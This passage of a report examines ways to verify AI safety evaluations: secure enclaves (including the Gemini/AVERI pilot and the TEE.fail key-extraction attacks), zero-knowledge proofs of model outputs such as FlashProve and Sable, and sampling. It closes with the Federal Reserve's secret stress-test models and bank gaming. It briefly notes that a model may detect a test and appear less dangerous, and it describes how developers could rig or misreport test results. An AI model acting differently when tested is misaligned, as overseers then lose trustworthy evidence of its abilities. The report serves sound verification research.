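OpenMined solves this by letting each side redact parts of its code. A program called syft-restrict checks that the redacted parts use only functions on an approved list. The list includes functions such as adding two arrays of numbers, but none that can send data over a network. The evaluator can then approve code that it can't fully read, knowing that the code can't leak the questions.

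The Gemini pilot fell short of this. Flash-Lite depends on some of Google's proprietary functions, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering, so some of the code was not inspected or checked against the list. Google told AVERI, which accepted the arrangement. Outsiders also could not rebuild the exact operating system, because each build takes private signing keys as inputs. Google's services signed and verified the attestation, so AVERI had to trust Google, whose model it was testing, to report honestly on the enclave.

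Even if all the code had passed the check, the approved list would protect the questions but wouldn't ensure that the score reflects how the public model behaves. Hidden code could use ordinary arithmetic to make the model refuse more requests during the test than it does for the public. To catch this, someone has to confirm that the public version runs the same code.

Developers also worry that hidden test code might leak the weights. Limiting the output to one score is a strong defence. A percentage with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, so it carries about 10 bits of information. The compressed Llama model has about 32 billion bits of weights, so stealing all of them this way would take more than 3 billion tests. AVERI received the full responses, which can carry far more information, so in that case the developer has more reason to inspect the test code.

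Someone also has to read the hidden test code and judge whether the test is any good. Schnabl and colleagues assign this to the regulator, who agrees on the code and questions in advance. In AVERI's pilot, MLCommons working groups that included AVERI representatives had defined the hazards and what counted as a violation, but MLCommons didn't share the prompts widely even with those groups. Restricting access sensibly protects against leaks, but it leaves very few people able to notice if the questions are too easy.

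### Models that need many chips

Flash-Lite fits on one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill 25 of these chips. In January, AVERI's founding paper, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), concluded that enclave tests would have to become significantly more efficient to be viable for frontier models. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting held that May, reached a similar view about models whose weights fill several terabytes. Google deferred this problem in its August pilots, and nobody appears to have published an enclave test of a model that size.

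Spreading a model across many protected chips also creates new ways for information to leak. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned in 2024 that the timing of messages between chips could reveal how a company had built its model.

Some of the engineering already exists in consumer products. Google's *Private AI Compute* announces a service that runs Gemini models on users' personal data in a sealed environment that Google says it can't look into. In a technical description, Google says the service spreads the work over several machines that use Google's own AI chips and check one another's attestations before exchanging data. An outside evaluator could probably use a similar system to test a large model, but Google would then be the chip designer, the cloud operator and the company under test.

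### The attacks of 2025

An attestation can be trusted only if the key that signs it stays secret. In 2025, several research teams showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat these protections cheaply. Keysight (2025) reports that two attacks, one by Georgia Tech and Purdue and the other by KU Leuven and Birmingham, needed equipment costing $50 to $1,000. Both worked on servers with an older type of memory. In October, a third attack, called TEE.fail, worked on current servers with Intel and AMD processors.

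The TEE.fail researchers obtained signing keys from "fully updated machines in trusted status" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). An evaluator who rejected every machine with outdated software would still have accepted these machines. Anyone with such a key can run a test on an unprotected machine and sign a statement that it ran in an enclave. They could then copy the secret questions, or test a different model and invent the score.

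Nvidia's GPUs were affected too because, as SecurityWeek explains, their attestation relies on the protected part of the Intel or AMD processor beside them. In its security announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated its position that its enclaves are not meant to protect against physical attacks of this kind. Neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix, according to SC Media.

The chip makers' position is reasonable for most cloud customers. An attacker would have to get into a guarded data centre and take over the machine's operating system, and the cloud company has a strong incentive to prevent that. The position is less reassuring when the cloud company is also the developer under test, as Google was in 2026. The pilot used an Intel processor with an Nvidia GPU, a combination that TEE.fail had broken ten months earlier.

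Trask, Messing and colleagues write that a cloud provider could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory, and would have to collude with the chip maker to cheat. After TEE.fail, both claims are too strong for this hardware. There is no sign that Google tried to cheat, but AVERI was relying on the company's restraint as well as on cryptography.

The pilot still improved on a promise not to keep logs. Under such a promise, an engineer could accidentally copy the questions into a training set. With an enclave, someone would have to deliberately attack the company's own servers to get the questions, which is harder to explain as an accident and probably involves several people. This protection is useful because some test questions reach training data by mistake.

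For more assurance, an evaluator could insist on a data centre that neither side controls. The May workshop also discussed enclosures that prevent or record physical tampering. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makes of enclave, so that the public can choose which signature to trust. This makes a false score harder to produce but a leak more likely. If each of three makes has an independent 10% chance of having been broken, there is a 0.1% chance that all three are broken, which would let someone forge every signature, and a 27% chance that at least one is broken, which would expose the secrets.

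Software mistakes can have the same effect as a physical attack. Before WhatsApp launched a feature that summarises private messages in an enclave, auditors found several flaws that would have compromised its privacy, and Meta fixed them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that "every unmeasured input and missing validation can become a vulnerability". If the attestation doesn't cover a setting, the operator can change it without altering the hash.

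This matters even more if the model might interfere. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, expect private tests to be especially important for cybersecurity. The pilot's technical report speculates that if a very capable model altered its own weights or sandbox, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt at once. But the system it describes hashes software as it loads, so the system would have to hash it again during the test to detect a later change.

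### Whether users get the model that passed

If the hardware is sound, a signed result shows only that this test ran on this model and gave this score. That is enough to prevent a developer from swapping in a weaker model unnoticed or an auditor from misreporting the score. A zero-knowledge proof could show the same without trust in a chip maker, but proving all of a large model's calculations has so far been much slower.

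The signature doesn't show how many other tests the developer ran. In the prototype, three runs of the same compressed model scored 48.6%, 51.4% and 52.6% on MMLU, partly because the model picks its words with some randomness. An enclave would sign all three, and the developer could publish only the highest. MINT Research says Meta tested 27 private variants on a public leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants each had a true accuracy of 50%, the best score among them on a 500-question test would typically be about 54.5%. On a test of dangerous abilities, the developer would choose the lowest score instead.

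The log also has to cover abandoned runs, because whoever hosts the enclave can switch it off at any time. In Schnabl's design, the enclave publishes an attestation when it boots, before it receives the model, so outsiders could count the tests that started but never finished. They wouldn't know which models those tests were for unless developers also had to register each model's hash beforehand.

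In the last step of that design, the replies users receive carry proof of the model's identity. This addresses a common doubt about safety tests, that a developer can pass with one version and release another. It could also catch honest mistakes, such as loading the wrong file. The May workshop summary describes proving which version of a model is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful, because it also helps a company detect tampering by its own staff. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that ties a model's outputs to a specific set of weights. Google's pilots stopped at the test, and nothing in their published design links the tested Flash-Lite to the one customers use.

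The same weights can behave differently in use if a company adds instructions, safety filters or tools such as web search. Each of these can make the model safer or more dangerous, so the hash would have to cover them too. The model may also detect the test and appear less dangerous than it is, which no hash can reveal.

Frequent updates are a more practical difficulty, because changing even one weight changes the hash and leaves the new version without a test result. Developers might ask to skip testing for small changes. A regulator could refuse if the test ran automatically, because both sides would already have approved the code and each new version would need only computing time. Tests graded by people, like AVERI's, would be harder to repeat for every update. A developer could run the automatic test on each version and use human graders only at fixed intervals or when the automatic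 score changed by more than an agreed amount.

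## Proving that a hidden model met a hidden threshold

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a hidden model scored below a hidden threshold, and unlike an enclave, it doesn't rely on a chip's signing key. For large language models, such proofs used to take minutes or hours per answer. In November 2026, Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve, which can prove that a model with 400 billion parameters produced a short answer. This takes about nine seconds per answer when it handles 24 answers together. At that speed, a developer could prove a model's answers to a 1,000-question multiple-choice test in an afternoon. It is harder to prove long answers or to keep the questions secret.

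### The statement to prove

Instead of starting from a score that a tester recorded, a stronger proof calculates the score from the model itself. It needs three public commitments: c_W to the model's weights W, c_T to the test T, and c_t to the threshold t. The test consists of n prompts, x₁ to xₙ, and their correct answers, a₁ to aₙ. Let F(W, x) be the model's reply to prompt x, and let g be 1 if a reply is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The developer then proves this statement:

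"I know W, T, t and salts r_W, r_T and r_t such that H(W, r_W) = c_W, H(T, r_T) = c_T, H(t, r_t) = c_t, and [g(F(W, x₁), a₁) + … + g(F(W, xₙ), aₙ)] / n < t."

If the model answers 570 of 1,000 questions correctly and the threshold is 60%, the last part of the proof shows that 0.57 < 0.60 without revealing either number.

The grading rule g has to be public, or at least committed to by someone other than the developer, because a developer with a secret rule could mark every answer wrong and prove a score of zero. A developer that wrote the test could do the same with a false answer key. An outside tester should therefore post c_T, and whoever approved the threshold should post c_t. The developer has to post c_W before it sees the questions, or it could train the model to fail exactly those questions, much as Luck and colleagues trained a model to excel on an audit they knew beforehand.

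Whoever makes the full proof must hold all the secrets. A developer won't hand over its weights, so the tester would have to show the developer the questions, and could not safely reuse them on the next model. The tester could keep the answer key and the threshold secret by splitting the work with the developer. The developer would return each answer with a proof that the committed model produced it, and the tester would check the proofs, count the correct answers and commit to the score. The tester would not have to take the developer's word for which model produced the answers, but the public would have to trust the tester's checking and counting.

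### Turning a neural network into equations

A language model converts text into numbers and passes them through many layers, which mostly multiply the numbers by weights and add up the results. A typical proof that it did so correctly has five steps:

1. The developer converts the model to whole-number arithmetic. Ordinary models use rounded decimals, and as Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, explains, their results can change with the software or the order of the additions. One changed word can alter everything the model writes after it.
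2. The developer runs the model, records every intermediate value in a table called the trace, and commits to the trace.
3. It writes each step of the calculation as an equation between values in the trace and the committed weights.
4. It combines the equations using random-looking numbers derived from a hash of the commitments. Since the developer can't predict these numbers when it fills in the trace, a false equation will almost certainly make the combination false too.
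5. The verifier checks the combined equation, using a few values that the developer reveals. A zero-knowledge version disguises those values with further random numbers.

A verifier can use random numbers to check the multiplication of two matrices (grids of numbers) with much less work than repeating it. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks two random numbers, say 10 and 1. Multiplying the second matrix by them gives 56 and 78, and multiplying the first matrix by those gives 212 and 480. Multiplying the claimed answer by 10 and 1 also gives 212 and 480, so it passes. If the developer had changed the 50 to 51, the claimed answer would have given 481 instead of 480. For two matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the full calculation takes 125 billion multiplications,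 and this check takes only 75 million. Many proof systems use a related method, the sumcheck protocol, which also works on values that the verifier can't see.

Non-linear functions are harder because they don't reduce to a few additions and multiplications. Softmax, for example, uses exponentials to calculate how much weight the model gives each earlier word. The usual solution is a precomputed table of inputs and outputs. The developer proves that each input-output pair in the trace appears in the table. Solberg estimates that running one text of 16,384 tokens through a model with 32 billion parameters produces about 600 billion trace entries and 700 billion lookups.

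Long texts take longer to prove because the model compares each token with the earlier ones, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which describes a system for proofs about training, softmax took 56% to 64% of the proving time on four models with between one and two billion parameters, even though the texts had only 512 tokens.

The whole-number arithmetic gives developers another way to cheat. Proof systems keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number, much as the appeal courts in the AUDIT example kept only the last three digits of a sum. Sable, a proof system from the company MoonMath.ai, uses the prime 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, or about 2.1 billion. If a developer replaced a true value with one larger by exactly that prime, the equation would still appear to hold. Sable must therefore also prove that values stay within limits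 where this can't happen, which requires more lookups.

### From GPT-2 to Llama 4 Maverick

The idea of proving a whole evaluation is older than the systems that can handle large models. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues proposed combining proofs of a model's outputs on a dataset into a certificate of its accuracy, bias or the result of a safety check. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the prover. Their design keeps the weights private but makes the test inputs public, so it suits a public benchmark better than a secret virology test.

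In the same year, a system called zkLLM proved runs of language models with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes each. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) object that zkLLM covered only certain parts of the process, such as softmax. Their system proves every token of a reply. It handled about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a newer Google model. With the work spread over several machines, it handled up to 1,855 a minute. Checking a proof took between 1 and 3.7 seconds.

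*NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, so different processors can work on different layers. It projects that a proof for GPT-2 would take about two minutes on 12 GPUs. The largest complete layer it measured used 128 numbers for each token, whereas GPT-2 uses 768.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) announced FlashProve on November 2. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta that uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. FlashProve proves only the calculations the model performs and its choice of which parameters to use. According to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026), the only earlier proof of this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. Part of FlashProve's improvement over that result comes from hardware, since the earlier test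 ran on a single DGX Spark, a small desktop machine.

| System | Model | Proving time | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Up to 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes per run | One run of the model |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | 174 and 86 tokens a minute | Every token of the reply |
| NanoZK | GPT-2 (projected) | About 2 minutes on 12 GPUs (projected) | Each layer, proved separately |
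| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens in 223 seconds on one H100 | By default, one token of the reply |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one RTX PRO 6000 | Every token, without fully hiding the weights |

FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture, which a company might also want to protect. Its default proof shows that one token was the committed model's top choice after a given text. That is enough for a multiple-choice question if the model answers with a single letter. Sable proves whole replies, including the random choices that models usually make between likely words, but each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights and therefore recommends the system for open models.

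Some companies also advertise speeds that outsiders can't check. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* describes a firm called Attestable, which reported 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100. As of August 12, Attestable had published nothing that would let anyone repeat the test.

### The cost of a 1,000-question test

At FlashProve's published speed, proving a model's answers to a 1,000-question multiple-choice test would take about 2.6 hours and cost about $8. This rough estimate assumes that each question fits within the system's limit of 1,024 tokens, the model answers with one letter, and an H100 with its supporting processors and memory rents for $3 an hour. At 24 questions per batch, the test needs 42 batches, and *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives the time per batch as 221 to 226 seconds. Committing to the weights takes another 39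 minutes, but the developer can reuse that commitment for about 16 million requests.

The proofs would take up about 19 gigabytes. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that checking one proof takes 17 seconds with 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds with one. The tester should therefore check 24 proofs at a time, one on each thread. If the threads don't slow each other down, this would take about 15 minutes, compared with nearly five hours for checking one proof at a time on all 24 threads.

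Proving the answers takes about 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as producing them. That would be a serious expense for a service with millions of users, but it hardly matters for a test. If a larger model used ten times as many parameters per token and the cost rose in proportion, proving 1,000 short answers would still cost only about $80.

The estimate changes for tests that let a model reason at length before it answers. Many tests of dangerous abilities allow thousands of words of reasoning, which exceeds FlashProve's limit. Sable takes 398 seconds to prove a text of 16,384 tokens, so 1,000 such answers would take 4.6 days on one GPU and cost $275 at the rental price Solberg uses, about $2.50 an hour. Twenty GPUs could finish in under six hours. But Solberg thinks 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model's weights, and a test of this size would produce 5% of that number.

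For closed models, the main obstacle is therefore engineering. A developer would need a system that hides the weights, as FlashProve does, and processes texts as long as those Sable can handle, and would need to adapt it to its own architecture. Сизов (2026) says in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, that there are no plans to deploy FlashProve at Anthropic or any other laboratory.

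### Proving only a sample

A developer can save most of the work by proving a random sample of the answers. It first commits to all 1,000 answers, and a public source of randomness then picks the ones it has to prove. If a share f of the answers is false and the tester checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one false answer is about

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

Suppose the model answers 630 questions correctly, but the developer falsifies 60 of those answers to lower the score to 57%. Then f is 6%, and a sample of 50 answers has a 95% chance of exposing the fraud. Those 50 proofs take about 11 minutes instead of 2.6 hours. If the developer refuses to prove one of the chosen answers, the tester has to treat that answer as false.

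Sampling works badly when the true score is close to the threshold. A developer that falsified 31 of the 630 correct answers would lower the score to 59.9%. A sample of 50 would catch this 79% of the time, and a sample of 100 would catch it 96% of the time. But if the model had answered exactly 600 questions correctly, a single false answer would be enough to pass, and 100 checks would have only a 10% chance of finding it. A proof of all 1,000 answers would almost certainly catch even that one. For Sable, Solberg puts the chance that a false proof passes at about 1 in 10³¹. A tester could therefore start with a sample and require the full proof if the score comes within a few points of the threshold.

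*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also proposes checking random samples from records that developers have committed to in advance. Sealed-off computers would re-run the sampled calculations, and the system would use zero-knowledge proofs only if they became the better option.

### Spot checks inside one answer

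A tester can also check just part of the calculation behind each answer. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a trace of the calculation with a hash tree, like the one proposed for North Korea's missile sites. The tester picks one of the model's final numbers at random and uses the committed weights to check that it follows from the numbers feeding into it. The tester then picks one of those numbers and repeats the check, working back layer by layer to the prompt. Checking isolated numbers would work less well, because differences between two models tend to appear only in the late layers.

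Compared with a full cryptographic proof, this method cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds, but its proofs are moderately larger. The team tested it on image classifiers and on Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model. It caught every substitution of a model that behaved very differently. Cheating that is harder to spot is more likely to be caught over many answers. If each answer has a 5% chance of exposing a developer that cheats on all of them, 100 answers have a 99.4% chance of doing so.

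However, Anchuri and colleagues admit that their check would rarely detect subtler changes a developer made to a language model's output, and they leave this problem open. On a multiple-choice test, a developer can alter the score by changing just one letter per question. The check also reveals parts of the weights and the trace, so it is of little use to a developer that wants to keep its model secret.

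*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes hiding the check from the developer. The user inserts three extra tokens at random places in an encrypted prompt and compares the model's outputs there with known values. For a prompt of 100 tokens, a cheating developer has about a 1 in 177,000 chance of guessing all three places. The method detected a model that had received only one extra step of training. But it assumes the weights are public, because someone has to compute the known values independently.

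### The tested model and the one customers use

A proof about a test covers the model behind c_W, but the developer might serve its customers a different one. FlashProve can show that ordinary replies came from the tested model if the developer attaches proofs to them that use the same c_W. The developer wouldn't have to prove every reply. If it secretly sent 1% of requests to an untested model, 300 randomly chosen replies would have a 95% chance of including at least one from that model. Checking a reply requires both its prompt and its text, so customers would have to check their own replies or agree to share both.

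These proofs would usually come too late to stop a harmful reply. FlashProve sends the reply first and proves it afterwards, according to the Chinese news report *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026). The report also notes that proofs of one model's work can't rule out that the company is training others at the same time. An untested model that only the company's own staff use could therefore escape the check.

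The whole-number version of a model also differs slightly from the ordinary one. FlashProve's version of Maverick chose a different next token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. For Sable's version of Qwen2.5, the figure was 13.7%. The effect on test scores can be much smaller. Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, the multiple-choice test used in the enclave prototype. But a difference of that size could still put a model that scored 59% over a 60% threshold.

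A developer could avoid the problem by serving customers the whole-number version. FlashProve also has an optional mode that accepts replies from the ordinary version if every token comes close enough to what the whole-number version would have chosen. A looser tolerance makes it easier to pass off an altered model as the tested one.

### Weak prompts and bad graders

A proof that a model scored below a danger threshold shows only that it failed the test, and a developer can easily arrange for a model to fail. Anthropic has suggested a related use, in which a developer proves that a model spent at least a million tokens looking for flaws in a piece of software without finding any. The proof would be genuine even if the developer had given the model vague instructions and no tools. The commitment to the test therefore has to cover the exact instructions, the tools and the number of attempts,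 and an expert has to judge whether they would bring out the model's full ability.

With whole-number arithmetic, a model that always picks its top choice gives the same answers every time, so a developer can't rerun the same test and keep the lowest score. The developer could still make small changes to the weights and try again, unless a log counts every model they commit to.

Free-text answers need a grader. A developer can use a second AI model to mark them, commit to that model too, and prove that it gave each mark. But the proof can't show that the marks were correct. Suppose the tested model answers 63% of the questions correctly, and the grader wrongly rejects one correct answer in ten but never accepts a wrong one. The measured score is then 56.7%, and the developer can validly prove that the measured score is below 60%. The tester could estimate the grader's error rate by having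 experts re-mark a random sample of the answers.

Like the proofs about secret laws, this one can't show that the rule itself, here the 60% threshold, was a sensible one.

The software that makes and checks the proofs can also contain mistakes. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that FlashProve's protocol accepts only true statements and hides the weights. It also wrote two separate programs for checking proofs, which agreed on every test proof. But according to Pogorelec, Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match. The program that makes the proofs has no formal verification. The public depends much more on the checker, because a correct checker would reject false proofs even if the program that makes them had a mistake. Such a mistake is mainly a risk to the developer, whose weights it might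 leak.

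## The Federal Reserve's secret stress test models and the fear of gaming

A zero-knowledge proof can show that someone applied a hidden rule, but not whether there was a good reason to hide it. The US Federal Reserve has faced that question over its annual stress test, which estimates how much capital each large bank would lose in a severe recession. The Fed used to publish the recession scenario but keep most details of its loss models secret, because it expected banks to exploit them. The banks' trade associations sued the Fed in December 2024. The Fed has since published the models, and on September 30, 2026, it finalized rules that invite comment every year on the scenarios and on any material changes to the models.

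### From an imaginary recession to a capital requirement

US authorities ran the first test in 2009, when investors didn't know which banks could survive the financial crisis. It covered 19 institutions and found that ten needed a total of $75 billion more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Michael Barr, who worked at the Treasury at the time and is now a Fed governor, recalls in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) that nine of the ten found private funding within six months.

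Since 2020, the results have directly affected how much capital a bank must hold. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) describes the procedure before the latest reforms:

1. The Fed takes each bank's balance sheet as of December 31.
2. By February 15, it publishes a "severely adverse" scenario, with paths for unemployment, house prices and other variables. Banks with large trading businesses also face a sudden market shock.
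3. The Fed's 21 models estimate each bank's revenues, expenses and losses over nine quarters.
4. The Fed finds the lowest point of the bank's capital ratio, which is its common equity divided by its assets, with riskier assets counting for more.
5. The fall from the starting ratio to the lowest point, plus a year of planned dividends, becomes the bank's "stress capital buffer". The minimum is 2.5%.

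Suppose a bank's capital ratio falls from 12% to 9.5% in the stress test, and the bank plans dividends worth 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets. Its buffer is 3%, or $30 billion if those assets total $1 trillion. If the bank could make the projected fall half a point smaller, it would need $5 billion less capital.

From 2019, the Fed described how its models were structured, listed their main variables and gave loss rates for some hypothetical loan portfolios. It withheld the full equations and coefficients, so nobody outside the Fed could rerun the test. A bank with a surprisingly bad result could not tell whether the Fed had changed a model, made a mistake or correctly found the bank riskier than before. Banks could appeal, and Goldman Sachs won an appeal in 2024.

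### The case for hiding the models

Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, gave the main reason for secrecy in a 2016 speech. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020) quotes his warning that under full disclosure banks would "take risks in areas not well-captured by the stress test".

For example, suppose the Fed's model correctly predicts that office loans would lose 7% in a recession, but predicts only a 4% loss for hotel loans, which would actually lose 10%. A bank that knows this can move $10 billion from office loans to hotel loans. It would then do better on the test because its projected losses would fall by $300 million, even though its actual losses in a recession would rise by $300 million.

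Barr adds that banks might invest less in their own risk management if they could rely on the Fed's models. Many banks might also crowd into the same assets that the models treat leniently, and one mistake in a model would then endanger them all at once. He compares full disclosure to "handing out the questions to the test in advance". The comparison suits the scenarios better than the models, which are closer to a marking scheme. Under the old timetable, banks saw the scenarios in February, too late to change the holdings being tested.

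Secrecy also protects bad models from criticism. In *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, Kupiec objects that confidentiality prevents independent checks of the models' accuracy. He uses data from the 2008 crisis to argue that inaccurate models could misdirect banking resources at great cost. If the Fed had underestimated losses on hotel loans, for example, secrecy would have made it harder for banks to exploit the mistake and for outside economists to find it.

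### When secrecy makes banks too cautious

A bank that can't predict its stress test result may avoid useful lending because the loans might worsen that result. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams use a mathematical model to weigh this harm from secrecy against the harm from gaming. A small example with invented figures shows how both harms arise.

Suppose a bank can buy government bonds, lend to small businesses or buy complicated securities. Compared with bonds, the loans earn the bank $4 million if they pass the test, and they are worth $5 million to society. The securities earn the bank $7 million if they pass, but the bank then holds too little capital against them, which costs society $20 million. If either investment fails the test, the bank loses $10 million. The bank thinks the loans have a 60% chance of passing and the securities have a 20% chance.

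If the regulator reveals nothing, the bank expects to lose money on the loans, since 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 10 = −1.6. The securities are worse, at 0.2 × 7 − 0.8 × 10 = −6.6. The bank therefore buys bonds, and small businesses get no loans.

If the regulator reveals everything, the bank buys the securities whenever they would pass, which happens 20% of the time. In the other 80% of cases, it makes the loans if they would pass, which happens 48% of the time overall. Society's average result is 0.2 × (−20) + 0.48 × 5 = −1.6.

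The regulator does best here by revealing only how it treats the loans. The bank then lends in the 60% of cases where the loans would pass, and otherwise buys bonds rather than the securities, which are still a bad gamble.

| What the regulator reveals | What the bank does | Average result for society |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always buys bonds | 0 |
| Its treatment of loans and securities | Buys securities 20% of the time, lends 48%, buys bonds 32% | −$1.6 million |
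| Its treatment of loans only | Lends 60% of the time, buys bonds 40% | +$3 million |

The regulator could also encourage lending by making the test easier. If the loans had a 90% chance of passing, the bank would expect to earn $2.6 million from them and would lend without knowing the model. Leitner and Williams find that an easier test can keep banks from being too cautious, but that some disclosure may still be best, for instance if banks are very willing to take risks or if capital shortfalls do little harm.

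Both conditions also favour disclosure in the example. If the securities cost society only $5 million instead of $20 million, full disclosure would give an average gain of $1.4 million, more than under complete secrecy. If a bank with a strong taste for risk valued the securities at $45 million, it would buy them even under secrecy, because its average gain would be positive (0.2 × 45 − 0.8 × 10 = 1). Society would then lose $4 million on average, compared with $1.6 million under full disclosure.

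In the paper, if disclosure can only increase or only decrease along the range of possible models, the best mixed policy is for the regulator to reveal its model on one side of a cutoff and hide it on the other. Without that restriction, the best policy is "single-peaked", meaning that disclosure rises to a maximum and then falls. A real regulator would struggle to calculate the cutoff or the peak, because it would need to know how much risk banks want and how much harm a shortfall would do. But the general result supports partial disclosure, which the Fed was already practising in a rough form from 2019.

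### Predictable results and cheap hedges

The Fed's published results became easier to predict even though its models were secret. *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Glasserman and Tangirala, 2015) compared four rounds of tests, starting with the one in 2009, and found that the results increasingly resembled those of the year before. For banks tested in both 2013 and 2014, the projected losses in the two years were "nearly perfectly correlated". According to American Banker, this was partly because the Fed's models and the banks' balance sheets had stabilized. Glasserman and Tangirala recommended more varied scenarios.

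A near-perfect correlation doesn't mean a bank could predict its exact loss. If three banks have projected losses of $10 billion, $20 billion and $60 billion one year, then $8 billion, $16 billion and $48 billion the next, the correlation is perfect, but every loss has fallen by a fifth. A bank could predict how it would compare with the others and still be unsure of its capital requirement. That may be why banks kept complaining about volatile requirements after researchers called the results predictable. Stable results also aren't evidence of gaming, because a bank whose business hardly changes should get similar results each year.

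More direct evidence of gaming comes from the late 2010s, when some banks bought what Barr calls "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, the banks would have had to keep renewing them, and prices would soon have become prohibitive. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

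Barr gives this case as a reason not to disclose more, but it also shows the limits of secrecy. The banks didn't need the Fed's equations because they already knew the test would involve a deep recession, since the Fed's published policy set a peak unemployment rate of at least 10% under normal conditions. Secret models can stop a bank from finding the exact asset whose risk the Fed underestimates, but they do little against a hedge that pays out in almost any version of the scenario.

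### The lawsuit and the published models

The legal argument against secrecy was years old. Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?*, a commentary that defends the Fed, reports the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's claim that the Fed's procedures violated the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. That law generally requires US agencies to publish proposed rules and consider public comments. After 2020, the banks had a stronger argument that the models worked like rules, because the results now fed directly into binding capital requirements.

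In their December 2024 lawsuit, the trade associations argued that the Fed should publish its proposed models and scenarios for comment. The Fed announced that month that it would do so, without waiting for a ruling. In October 2025, it published the models' equations, variables, coefficients and limitations, along with its reasons for choosing them and the alternatives it had considered. Anyone can now examine the models, and a bank can use them to check its own result. The public can't fully recompute that result because the detailed data that banks submit stay confidential.

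The Fed proposed to publish draft scenarios by October 15, final scenarios by February 15 and model documentation by May 15, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025). It also proposed to answer substantive comments on any material change to a model before using the changed model.

To limit gaming, the Fed proposed moving the stress test's main balance sheet date from December 31 to September 30, so that banks could not adjust their loans after seeing the draft scenarios. It also proposed choosing the market shock date from a full year instead of a five-month period, so that a trading bank that wanted to look safe on that date would have to look safe all year. However, the earlier balance sheet date would make the test's data three months older.

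These measures work well against temporary tricks but not against a lasting shift. A bank that permanently moves $10 billion from office loans to hotel loans will hold the hotel loans on every possible date. To stop that, the Fed has to notice and correct the weakness in its model, and the comment process slows corrections.

The overhaul also delayed the use of new results. Bloomberg's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026) reports that in February the Fed froze the buffers until 2027. Campbell's *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (2026) reports that in the June test the banks' total capital fell by less than in any test since the 2020 reform. This good result is weak evidence about the effects of disclosure, because the Fed was still using its 2025 methodology (Federal Reserve, 2026) and Barr had described the proposed scenario as mild compared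 with earlier ones.

The Fed adopted the final rules by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). They largely match the 2025 proposals, according to a Chinese news report (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). Trading banks will face two market shocks a year, and the Fed will count the one that causes the larger loss. From 2028, each bank's buffer will depend on the average of its last two results. The Fed expects the changes to cut the yearly volatility of capital requirements by about half. Averaging alone would have that effect if results varied independently from year to year. Averaging does less to prevent gaming, because a bank that makes its balance sheet look safer for one test still gets half the benefit in each of two years.

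### Who gains from publication

The Fed expects publication to make the test more credible and to draw better criticism from academics, analysts and banks. It also expects banks that can predict their requirements to plan better and perhaps lend more. The trade associations agree, and disclosure has had support within the Fed too. Hintze (2026), in *Fed's Stress-Test Transparency Proposals Seen as 'Step in the Right Direction'*, names Randal Quarles, the Fed's head of supervision from 2017 to 2021, as an advocate.

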